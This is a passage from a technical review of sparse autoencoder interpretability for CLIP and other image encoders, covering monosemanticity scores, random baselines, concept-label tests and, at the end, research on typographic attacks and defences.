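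| Koala 1 and koala 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Koala 1 and bus | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Koala 2 and bus | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The products sum to 0.74 and the weights to 1.16, so the score is 0.64. If the latent were equally active on all three images, each pair would have the same weight and the score would be 0.33. The bus lowers the first score only a little because it barely activates the latent.

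With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs per unit, but nobody has to go through them one by one. If $\mathbf{u}_n$ is the judging encoder's vector for image $n$, rescaled to length 1, the same score equals

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\big\|\sum_n\tilde a_n\mathbf{u}_n\big\|^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n\tilde a_n\big)^2-\sum_n\tilde a_n^2}$$

When many images activate the unit, the subtracted terms have little effect on the score. The score is then roughly the squared length of the average image vector, with each image weighted by how strongly it activates the unit. This average is longest when the vectors point the same way, because vectors that point in many directions nearly cancel.

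### Two versions of the formula

The formula above is from the published version of the paper. The preprint divides by $N(N-1)$ instead, where $N$ is the number of images. That counts every pair in the dataset, including the vast majority in which at least one image doesn't activate the unit. With 50,000 images, the koala latent would score about 0.0000000006 under the preprint's formula.

Under the preprint's formula, a latent that is active on a fraction $p$ of the images can score at most about $p^2$. To reach 0.9, it would have to be active on about 95% of the images, so it would not be sparse. Yet both versions of the paper report the same scores for latents, many of them close to 1, which only the published formula can produce.

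A later reimplementation confirms this. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on vectors that represent small areas of land in satellite data. They followed Pach and colleagues' released code to compute the score, and their formula divides by the sum of the weights.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used the preprint's misprinted formula and got mean scores between 0.0004 and 0.106. They contrasted these with the much higher scores in the original paper, and noted that their own SAEs worked on patch tokens rather than whole images. This may well account for some of the gap. But the misprinted formula also favours units that are active on many images, and their results follow this pattern closely. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset they tested, the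 SAE type with about half of its latents active scored highest of the three types, and the one with under 1% active scored lowest. Their finding that MS does not correlate with rival scores is therefore about a different quantity from the one Pach and colleagues measured.

### What Pach and colleagues found

They studied the CLIP model that LLaVA-1.5 uses, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. Using ImageNet images, they trained SAEs on the CLS token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and on the final embedding in the joint space. They compared plain BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs that also use BatchTopK. Both types had an average of $K=20$ active latents per image and expansion factors from 1 to 64.

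Pach and colleagues first compare the highest-scoring neuron and latent in each layer. The best neuron scored 0.01 in every layer. Even with an expansion factor of 1, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.73 in the BatchTopK SAEs and between 0.82 and 0.86 in the Matryoshka SAEs. With an expansion factor of 64, the best latent scored 1.00 in all ten cases. Results were similar for Matryoshka SAEs on three other image encoders (WebSSL, SigLIP and AIMv2), where the best latents scored between 0.59 and 0.83 at an expansion factor of 1 and the best neurons scored 0.01.

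The best unit out of several thousand is a poor guide to the rest, and the averages are far lower. The mean neuron scored 0.0135. The results for the Matryoshka latents, with the expansion factor in the column headings, were as follows:

| CLIP vector | Best, ×1 | Best, ×64 | Mean, ×1 | Mean, ×4 | Mean, ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Layer 17 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
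| Layer 22 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Layer 23 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Joint embedding | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

In the late layers, latents score about 0.2 on average, and slightly less when BatchTopK is used without the Matryoshka loss. The scores vary widely. For the joint embedding, the mean is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.19. At layer 11, halfway through the network, both types of SAE have mean scores between 0.03 and 0.06. These are still higher than the neurons' scores, but they suggest that the typical latent there is active on images with little visible in common.

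The mean monosemanticity score peaks at an expansion factor of about 4 or 8 and then falls, and for the joint embedding it is lower at 64 than at 1. The number of high-scoring latents still rises, because the dictionary grows from 768 latents to 49,152. A researcher who wants a clean latent for a particular concept is more likely to find one in the wide dictionary, but a latent picked at random from it is likely to be less monosemantic.

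With an expansion factor of 1, the SAE for the joint embedding has 768 latents for 768 dimensions, so it has no extra room to separate concepts. About 90% of its latents still scored higher than the neurons. Pach and colleagues conclude that training an SAE to reconstruct each vector from few latents separates concepts even without extra width.

### Why every neuron scores 0.01

The neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform. At the joint embedding, their standard deviation is 0.0002, and the highest and lowest scores both round to 0.01. All 768 neurons are unlikely to be polysemantic to exactly the same degree.

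This result comes from how the score weights pairs of images. A neuron has a positive or negative activation on every image. Rescaling sends its lowest activation to 0 and its highest to 1, which leaves most images near the middle, so nearly every pair contributes to the score. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, a neuron's ten strongest are koalas that the judging encoder considers identical, each with a rescaled activation of 1. The other 990 images have an activation of 0.5, and any pair that includes one of them has a similarity of 0.0135. The neuron's score is then 0.0138. If the other 990 images had an activation of 0, as they could for a latent, the score would be 1.

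A unit that is equally active on every image gets a score that Benson and colleagues call the uniform level, which is the average similarity between two images in the dataset. On their satellite images this level was 0.262, and the dimensions of their original vectors averaged 0.263 to 0.265. Units from two older methods, PCA and ICA, scored the same to within 0.003, and they are also active on nearly every input.

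A neuron's score of 0.01 is thus weak evidence that the neuron is polysemantic, because the score mostly reflects that neurons are active everywhere. A fairer comparison would set all but a neuron's highest activations to zero before computing the score.

The latents' scores are better evidence, because sparsity alone does not raise the score. A latent that was active on a random 2% of ImageNet would also score about 0.01. A mean of 0.2 requires that the images activating a latent resemble each other more than random images do. The scores do not show that the SAE *learned* good directions, however, since Benson and colleagues found that SAEs with random, untrained decoder directions achieve much of the same gain.

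### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues also ran a user study, which avoids the problem with neurons because it uses only the strongest activations. They sampled units at random from CLIP's joint embedding, from a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE trained on it, and from an SAE trained on SigLIP. Annotators saw two grids, each showing the 16 training images that most activated one unit, and answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" On Mechanical Turk, 71 annotators judged 1,000 pairs at two cents per answer. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority answer counted.

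The table shows how often the majority chose the unit with the higher score, depending on how far apart the two scores were. Guessing would give 50%. Pach and colleagues did the comparison once with DINOv2 as the judging encoder and once with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B.

| Difference in score | Agreement, DINOv2 as judge | Agreement, CLIP ViT-B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 66% | 81% |
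| 0.2–0.3 | 71% | 93% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85% | 93% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 93% | – |
| 0.6–0.7 | 94% | – |
| 0.7–0.8 | 96% | – |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100% | – |

Overall agreement is 82.8% with DINOv2 when every size of difference is weighted equally. Annotators can hardly see a difference of less than 0.1, but they almost always agree with the score when the difference exceeds 0.5. Each pair in the last row must contain a latent that scores about 0.8 or more, alongside either a neuron or a poor latent. Annotators preferred the high-scoring latent in all 63 pairs. This is reasonable evidence that the best latents have more uniform top images than neurons, although the agreement figures do not separate neurons from poor latents.

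The study tests less than the word "monosemantic" implies. The question annotators answered is close to the definition of the score, so high agreement mainly shows that DINOv2 similarity matches human judgments of which photographs look alike, not that a unit responds to one concept. The annotators also saw only 16 images per unit, and a latent whose top 16 are all koalas could be weakly active on thousands of unrelated pictures. The score does account for those weaker activations, which is one advantage over looking at grids of top images.

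### The cost in reconstruction

A cleaner dictionary usually reconstructs the original vectors less well. Pach and colleagues varied $K$ for Matryoshka SAEs on the joint embedding:

| $K$ | Variance explained | Mean MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

(The appendix gives the expansion factor of these SAEs as 16, but the figures for $K=20$ match the paper's other results for a factor of 1.)

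With $K=1$, the average image activates a single latent, so the SAE does little more than sort images into 768 groups. The groups are fairly uniform, which gives the highest mean score in the table, but the reconstruction loses more than two thirds of the variance. Choosing an SAE by MS alone would lead to something like this. Pach and colleagues settled on $K=20$ as a compromise. Even with that setting, at an expansion factor of 1, the reconstruction misses a third of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, and the latents' scores don't measure what that third contains.

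The Matryoshka loss reduces explained variance by a smaller amount. For the joint embedding, Matryoshka SAEs explain about 3 percentage points less variance than plain BatchTopK SAEs at expansion factors up to 4, and about 1 point less at 16 and 64. Widening the Matryoshka SAE from an expansion factor of 1 to 64 with $K=20$ raises its explained variance from 66.8% to 78.2%, even though the mean score falls.

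MS is computed for each unit separately, so a dictionary with a hundred copies of the same koala latent could have a high average. Pach and colleagues checked for copies in a Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 latents by comparing the top 16 images of every latent with those of every other. Only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs had any image in common, and only 20 pairs shared more than half of their combined images. The latents are therefore not copies, but they could still split a single concept between them. For example, a latent for koalas facing left and one for koalas facing right would share no images.

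### The judging encoder sets the scale

When image similarity is measured with CLIP ViT-B instead of DINOv2, the same neurons have a mean score of 0.48. The score is higher because CLIP's image embeddings all lie in one region of its space, so even two unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.5. The mean latent score in the Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4 also rises, from 0.23 to 0.62. The mean latent score is 17 times the mean neuron score under DINOv2 but only 1.3 times under CLIP, so neither ratio measures how much more monosemantic latents are than neurons.

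One can make the two judges more comparable by measuring how far a latent gets from the neurons' level $b$ towards a perfect score:

$$\frac{\text{MS}-b}{1-b}$$

For the joint embedding, this gives about 0.22 with DINOv2 and 0.27 with CLIP, so the judges roughly agree. At layer 11 it gives 0.04 and 0.13, so the judges differ there in more than scale. Some latents at layer 11 presumably group images by properties that CLIP weights more heavily than DINOv2 does, and a low score from one judge might only mean that the judge is unsuitable for that latent.

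The same concern applies to any concept that doesn't depend on visual resemblance. Daujotas found a latent in CLIP for "there being two of something", which would be active on two dogs, two cups and two aeroplanes. The judging encoder's embeddings of these pictures would probably be quite dissimilar, so the latent would get a low score even though it responds to one concept.

MS also puts latents for broad concepts at a disadvantage. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things labeled with their place in the tree of species. They matched the sizes of the nested groups to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. The mean score rose at every level, from 0.06 for the three latents in the first group to 0.24 for the latents in the last. The top images of the later latents also tended to show more closely related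 species, although that trend was uneven. Matryoshka training is supposed to put broad concepts first. A latent for all birds would score low even if it were active on every bird and on nothing else, because it would cover both hummingbirds and ostriches. MS does not distinguish such a latent from one that mixes two unrelated subjects.

### Why the best score rises with width

A perfect score of 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because a set of different photographs seems unlikely to score much above 0.9. Pach and colleagues show latents with a score of 0.9 whose top images are all close-ups of koalas or all scenes of ice hockey.

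If a latent is active on only two images, only that pair has any weight. The weight cancels out of the fraction, so the score is just the similarity between the two images. If they are nearly identical, the latent scores nearly 1, however weakly it responds to either.

In very wide dictionaries, some latents are likely to get extreme scores by chance because they are active on so few images. With an expansion factor of 1 and an L0 of 20, the average latent for the joint embedding is active on about 1,300 of the 50,000 validation images. With a factor of 64, it is active on about 23, and many latents must be active on fewer. The lowest scores also suggest an effect of chance. For the Matryoshka SAEs on the joint embedding, the lowest score falls from 0.01 at an expansion factor of 1 to −0.12 at 64. A negative score means that a latent's images are less alike than two random photographs usually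 are, which can easily happen by chance when only two or three images count. A dictionary with 49,152 latents also has 64 times as many chances of an extreme value as one with 768. The ten perfect scores at an expansion factor of 64 are therefore probably due more to the small number of images than to unusually pure concepts.

Benson and colleagues guard against this by excluding latents that are active on fewer than 20 samples, and they treat maximum scores as comparable only between dictionaries of the same width. The comparison at an expansion factor of 1 satisfies the width condition, so it is the most reliable. Its best latents score 0.57 to 0.86, in dictionaries of only 768 or 1,024 latents.

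### A score for images only

MS is calculated only from images. A latent in the joint embedding space could score 0.9 on photographs of koalas whether the caption "a koala in a tree" activated it strongly or not at all. Pach and colleagues mention adapting the score to text as future work. Their SAEs would be poorly suited to finding concepts shared by images and text in any case, because the SAEs were trained on images alone, and four of the five vectors they studied come from layers of the image encoder that captions never pass through.

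A dictionary in which images and text have nothing in common can therefore still score high. MS may even give lower scores to latents that connect pictures with language inside the image encoder. If a latent were active both on photographs of koalas and on photographs of signs reading "koala", the signs and the animals would probably have low similarity when measured with a model such as DINOv2, and the latent would score lower than one that responded only to the animals.

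## Do these gains survive baselines and independent tests?

Neurons are a weak baseline for an SAE because they are active on every image and latents are not. A stricter baseline is a second SAE with the same width and sparsity but wholly or partly random weights. If the random SAE scores as well as the trained one, the score reflects width and sparsity rather than anything the trained SAE learned.

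### Why random latents can look tidy

An untrained latent still has an encoder direction and is active on the images that lie furthest along that direction. CLIP gives similar photographs similar vectors, so a random latent has nearly the same activation on two close-ups of koalas and is usually active on both or neither. If the latent is active on only 2% of images, those images will probably resemble each other more than a random 2% would. In an autoencoder with 50,000 random latents, a few will also have uniform top images by luck.

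Researchers use three versions of this control:

- In an untrained SAE, all the weights are random.
- A frozen-encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions and learns only its activation thresholds and decoder.
- A frozen-decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions, but its encoder learns.

A latent's label and its MonoSemanticity score (MS) depend only on which images activate it, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore still learn good latents by these measures. If it matches a fully trained SAE, that shows the measures don't depend on decoder directions, not that learning was unnecessary.

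### Random baselines on language models and CLIP

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. Each 100-dimensional vector was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, some used far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequently used. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions.

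They then trained ordinary and partly frozen SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One partly frozen version, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify texts by properties such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing copies latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

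| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every metric. The headline comparison takes the probing score from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. Across both models, with three seeds each, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the ties are also weak evidence that the baselines are as good, because a useless SAE can score nearly as well as a trained one on editing. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and probed at exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.485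 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

The interpretability test had a language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it most, then use that description to predict which other texts would activate it. Trained latents averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. This is consistent with interpretability depending on the encoder, which is trained freely in the soft-frozen SAE.

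The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly at right angles to any given concept, so a latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that concept. Even so, probing and editing scores seem fairly insensitive to the decoder directions. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the free component to 0.31 and explained variance from 79% to 69%, but probing falls only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

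When Korznikov and colleagues probed with five latents at once, the trained SAEs still beat the best baseline by only 3–8%. This is a mild test of one defense that could be made of SAEs, that concepts belong to groups of latents rather than to single ones.

Their evidence on CLIP is much thinner. They took released SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 and made untrained copies with the same architecture. From each, they chose latents active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and showed ImageNet images at several activation levels, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the untrained ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They reported no score, and nobody judged the images blind. Three of the four layers are in roughly the first two-thirds of the network, where Pach and colleagues' results on a larger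 CLIP suggest monosemanticity would be low anyway.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three frozen baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric.

### A frozen dictionary on satellite images

On satellite images, a frozen-decoder SAE achieved much of the trained SAEs' gain in MS. Benson and colleagues also tested latents against published maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups such as water and cropland. On one of their two sets of embeddings, 88% of trained latents aligned with at most one group, while the median dimension of the original embeddings aligned with 12. The frozen-decoder SAE's latents also aligned with few groups, and Benson and colleagues attribute this selectivity to sparsity.

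The way they define alignment makes that very plausible. They use a latent's activation to separate pixels of a class from an equal number of other pixels, and count the latent as aligned if the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is at least 0.65. The AUROC is the probability that a random pixel of the class has a higher activation than a random other pixel, with ties counting as half. Suppose a latent is active on a fraction $f$ of the class and nowhere else. Then

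$$\text{AUROC}=f+\tfrac12(1-f)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{f}{2}$$

and it needs $f\ge 0.3$ to count. A latent that responds only to rice paddies would fail to align with cropland unless paddies made up 30% of it. Most of the trained latents in fact aligned with no group at all, so a low count does not mean that a latent has one clear meaning.

The trained SAEs left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen-decoder SAE. At equal sparsity, they also gave better reconstructions than PCA, ICA, non-negative matrix factorisation and the raw dimensions.

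The effect of sparsity on scores should carry over to CLIP, because it follows from how the scores work. The reconstruction result is less certain to carry over, because one set of satellite vectors has only 64 dimensions. Among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the nearest to any given concept typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with it. With the same expansion factor in CLIP's 768-dimensional joint space, the figure is about 0.14, so a random dictionary fits individual concepts much less well there.

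The closest evidence comes from SigLIP, another image encoder trained with captions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) trained both frozen-decoder and fully trained SAEs on SigLIP's patch tokens. The frozen-decoder SAEs left 14.0% of the variance unexplained with 929 latents active per token, while the fully trained ones left 9.6% unexplained with 223. Learned directions are clearly better for compact reconstruction, but these figures don't measure interpretability.

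### Tests against human labels

A more direct test is to check whether latents correspond to concepts that people have already labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this with two datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the CLS tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2.

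To match a latent with a concept, they treat the latent as a yes-or-no detector and compute its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are right) with recall (the share of the concept's images that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{correct detections}}{\text{images that activate it}+\text{images with the concept}}$$

Suppose 100 images show a striped breast, and a latent is active on 80 images, 60 of which show one. Its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. Because an SAE may split a concept among several latents, the method can add up to two more and count a detection if any of them is active. If a second latent is active on 30 other images, 25 of which show a striped breast, the pair scores 170/210, or 0.81. This works when the latents cover different cases of a concept, such as broad stripes and fine stripes, but not when one latent represents "striped" and another "breast",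 because a detection would then require both to be active together.

The best of thousands of latents can score well by chance, and the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with width. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score when they compare dictionaries. They built a second test from pairs of images that differ in one concept. An image generator changed a single attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene, and 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained after checking. Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents switch on when a concept appears and off when it disappears. If the latents for the added attribute switch on in 60% of bird pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2.

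Comparisons with untrained SAEs and random activations give the clearest evidence so far that training an SAE on CLIP makes a difference. Matching scores dropped markedly for both baselines, and TAPAScore dropped to near zero. Latents that matched a label by chance would not be expected to respond when the concept changed in a new image.

MS, by contrast, barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on either dataset, which is a serious problem for using average MS as evidence of learning. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that MS was not designed to rate a whole SAE, and averaging over all latents can hide a few excellent ones. CUB is also a difficult case for MS because every image shows a bird, so even unrelated pictures are presumably quite similar.

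The trained latents are still far from a complete set of human concepts. All the SAEs scored well below linear classifiers trained on the original CLIP vectors for each concept, so CLIP holds information that no small group of latents isolates. Some matches were also wrong. The latent matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of which showed no ball. The latents matched to orange upperparts were active on birds with orange underparts. Other apparent errors were mistakes in the labels, and a latent for an unlabelled concept cannot score at all.

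Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes because wider ones often responded less reliably to the edits. For CLIP on the bird data, matching peaked at 512 latents for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, both fewer than the 1,024 dimensions of the CLS token. But these SAEs were trained only on the bird photographs, and for both types, reconstruction error on new images rose with width, a sign of overfitting. The best size may be larger for an SAE trained on millions of varied images.

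The comparison also leaves out neurons and PCA, so it shows that trained latents match human concepts better than random latents do, but not that they do better than CLIP's own neurons.

### Tests against written explanations

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the explain-and-predict test, which doesn't need a fixed list of concepts, from language models. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA-1.5 describe every square. A language model, Gemma, receives the descriptions for five of a latent's top images and the latent's activation in each square, then explains what the latent responds to. It uses this explanation to predict the activations in five other top images and five random ones. The correlation between predicted and real activations is the autointerpretability score, or AIS.

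The tests covered 27 SAEs, three types on each combination of three encoders (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets (CUB, Caltech101 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet). The mean AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left over, averaged 0.35 with under 1% of latents active. Plain ReLU SAEs averaged 0.26 with about half active, and TopK SAEs averaged 0.08 with about a fifth active. So a written explanation usually predicts a latent's activations only loosely.

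It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the latents, because the descriptions discard most visual detail and many of Gemma's explanations were generic. The human check was also small, with sixteen people doing the same task for two latents, "branches" and "water". Their scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.62 over 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Gemma outscored the average person on these two latents, which suggests it is at least competent at the task.

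In one setup, shuffling the descriptions lowered the AIS from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma does rely on what the squares contain. But the main experiments do not compare the latents with neurons, PCA or an untrained SAE, so it is unclear whether an AIS of 0.35 is much better than a random latent would get.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that AIS did not correlate strongly with standard measures such as reconstruction and sparsity, so good reconstruction from few latents does not guarantee that an SAE is interpretable.

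### A score without an outside judge

MS depends heavily on the encoder that judges which images are similar. The Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), from Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, avoids this by using the SAE's own latents to compare images. A latent counts as active on an image if it exceeds its average activation on the training data. Let $B_n$ be the set of latents active on image $n$. For latent $k$, the score is the average of

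$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

over pairs of images that both activate $k$. Suppose a latent for wings is active on two photographs, one of which also activates latents for beaks, feathers and sky, and the other for beaks, feathers and branches. They share three latents out of five, so this pair scores 0.6. The assumption is that images with one concept in common tend to share others as well.

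Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three models: DINOv3, CLIP ViT-B/32 and BLIP2, another vision-language model. When they used each model to score its own SAEs, CLIP's dictionary had the highest MS in all 18 setups. CLIP had the highest TMS in 13 setups and BLIP2 in 5, with smaller gaps between the models. Most of CLIP's lead in MS probably comes from its crowded embedding space, which inflates the score.

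Within a single dictionary, the two scores usually rank latents similarly. Their rank correlation exceeded 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 dictionaries but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The choice of score therefore matters most when comparing dictionaries from different encoders, though it also changes which latents look best in some CLIP dictionaries.

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether the scores predict anything useful by training a linear classifier on each SAE's latents and setting the most important latents for a class to zero. Accuracy on that class should fall further if a few latents carry the concept. With four latents removed, the correlation between a CLIP SAE's average score and the fall in accuracy was 0.86 for TMS and 0.65 for MS. For BLIP2, the correlation was higher for MS (0.75) than for TMS (0.62), and for DINOv3 the two were nearly equal. With 32 latents removed, neither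 score predicted the fall in accuracy for CLIP.

Sparsity may explain part of these correlations. If every image has $K$ active latents, two images that share only latent $k$ still score $1/(2K-1)$, which is 0.05 for $K=10$ and 0.008 for $K=64$. Thresholding changes these values, but sparser SAEs still get higher scores from sparsity alone. They also use fewer latents for each class, so removing a few does more damage.

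A deeper concern is that the SAE is evaluated using its own latents, so a hundred latents that were always active together would all get high scores, whatever they responded to. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking that a latent's images also have similar vectors in the original model, which would catch some of these cases. An untrained SAE would be another obvious control.

### Does retraining give the same latents?

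SAEs trained with different random seeds often learn different latents, so some latents may reflect the training run rather than the encoder. Li cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which many latents had no close counterpart in an SAE trained on the same data from another seed.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for large vision models, address this by requiring each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Separate runs should agree more often because they have a much smaller set of directions to choose from. However, Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to how they are initialised and to the metric that measures it. Agreement between runs is less surprising if they have similar starting points. Agreement also doesn't prove that latents are meaningful,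 since two frozen-decoder SAEs with the same seed have identical directions.

Matching decoder directions can miss a difference that matters in practice. Two latents may add the same direction but be active on different patches, so that removing them changes the model differently. Li tested this by removing a latent from one SAE, separately removing its match from another, and comparing the two changes in the encoder's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

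$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

summed over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon\le 0.25$. This is fairly lenient, because a second change in the right direction but only half as large still passes.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings (layer 6 of DINOv2, layer 11 of DINOv2 with a narrower dictionary, and layer 11 of SigLIP) and compared 2,560 pairs of matched latents per setting. Depending on the setting, between 12% and 70% of the latents had a single counterpart with nearly the same effect.

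None of the pairs passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, or when Li shuffled the matches. These zeros are less impressive than they look. At the layer where the SAE works, the same error can be written as

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible $r$, the error is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87 to pass. A random direction has almost no chance of that. The formula also shows why direction alone is not enough. With equal strengths and $c=0.95$, a pair passes if $\rho$ is 0.95 but fails if it is 0.90.

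Checking pairs at this layer takes much less compute than running the rest of the network, and it mispredicted the final result for at most 1.3% of pairs. Researchers who want to remove or steer a latent could use this check to find latents that recur in several runs.

Two SAEs may have found the same information even when their latents don't match, because one may use a single latent where the other uses three. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which groups of directions reproduced across seeds even though individual ones did not. The most active latents may be more stable than the rest, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found for SigLIP embeddings. But labels, heatmaps and steering all rely on individual latents. For those uses, a latent that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the encoder itself treats the corresponding concept as a unit.

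## Do latents separate written words from depicted objects?

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found multimodal neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name. They also showed how to exploit this with what they called a typographic attack. For example, CLIP may classify a picture of a dog as a mouse if the dog wears a tag with the word "mouse". The tag is part of the picture, so the image encoder has to recognize the word from pixels.

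There are two possible explanations for a multimodal neuron. CLIP may have a single direction for "mouse" that both the animal and the word activate, or it may have separate directions for the animal and the word, and the neuron happens to overlap with both. In the second case, a good SAE should have a latent for each, and researchers could switch off the word's latent while keeping the animal's.

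### How well the attacks work

*Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) collected early examples using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as options. When "bee" was written over a Granny Smith apple, CLIP labeled the picture a bee with more than 98% confidence in one case. The size of the text also mattered. A small "bike" written over a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while a larger "mountain bike" changed the answer. Writing "beetle" on the apple also produced the answer "bee", possibly because the two words are related in meaning or because they share their first three letters.

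The attack can also work without words. Noever and Noever describe an example from Goh and colleagues in which dollar signs drawn over a poodle made CLIP classify the image as a "piggy bank".

Written words can still mislead CLIP-based systems. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) added CLIP to the software of a simulated household robot and placed stickers in its surroundings, each printed with the name of the object the robot had to fetch. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 episodes they analysed.

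Most tests of defences use three sets of photographs, mostly of everyday objects with a wrong word on a sticky note. CLIP labels each photograph from a list that includes both the objects and the written words, and its accuracy is the share of photographs it labels with the correct object. The largest set, RTA-100, comes from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) and has 1,000 photographs in 100 categories. By their count, the set from Materzyńska and colleagues has 171 photographs and the PAINT set has 110.

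### Words and objects in the joint space

In 2022, Materzyńska and colleagues tried to separate written from visual concepts by applying a learned linear map to the outputs of both CLIP encoders. When Azuma and Matsui tested the released map for CLIP ViT-B/32, it raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' own photographs from 43% to 78%, but lowered average accuracy across ten ordinary image datasets from 62% to 50%. The map therefore removed much visual information along with the written information.

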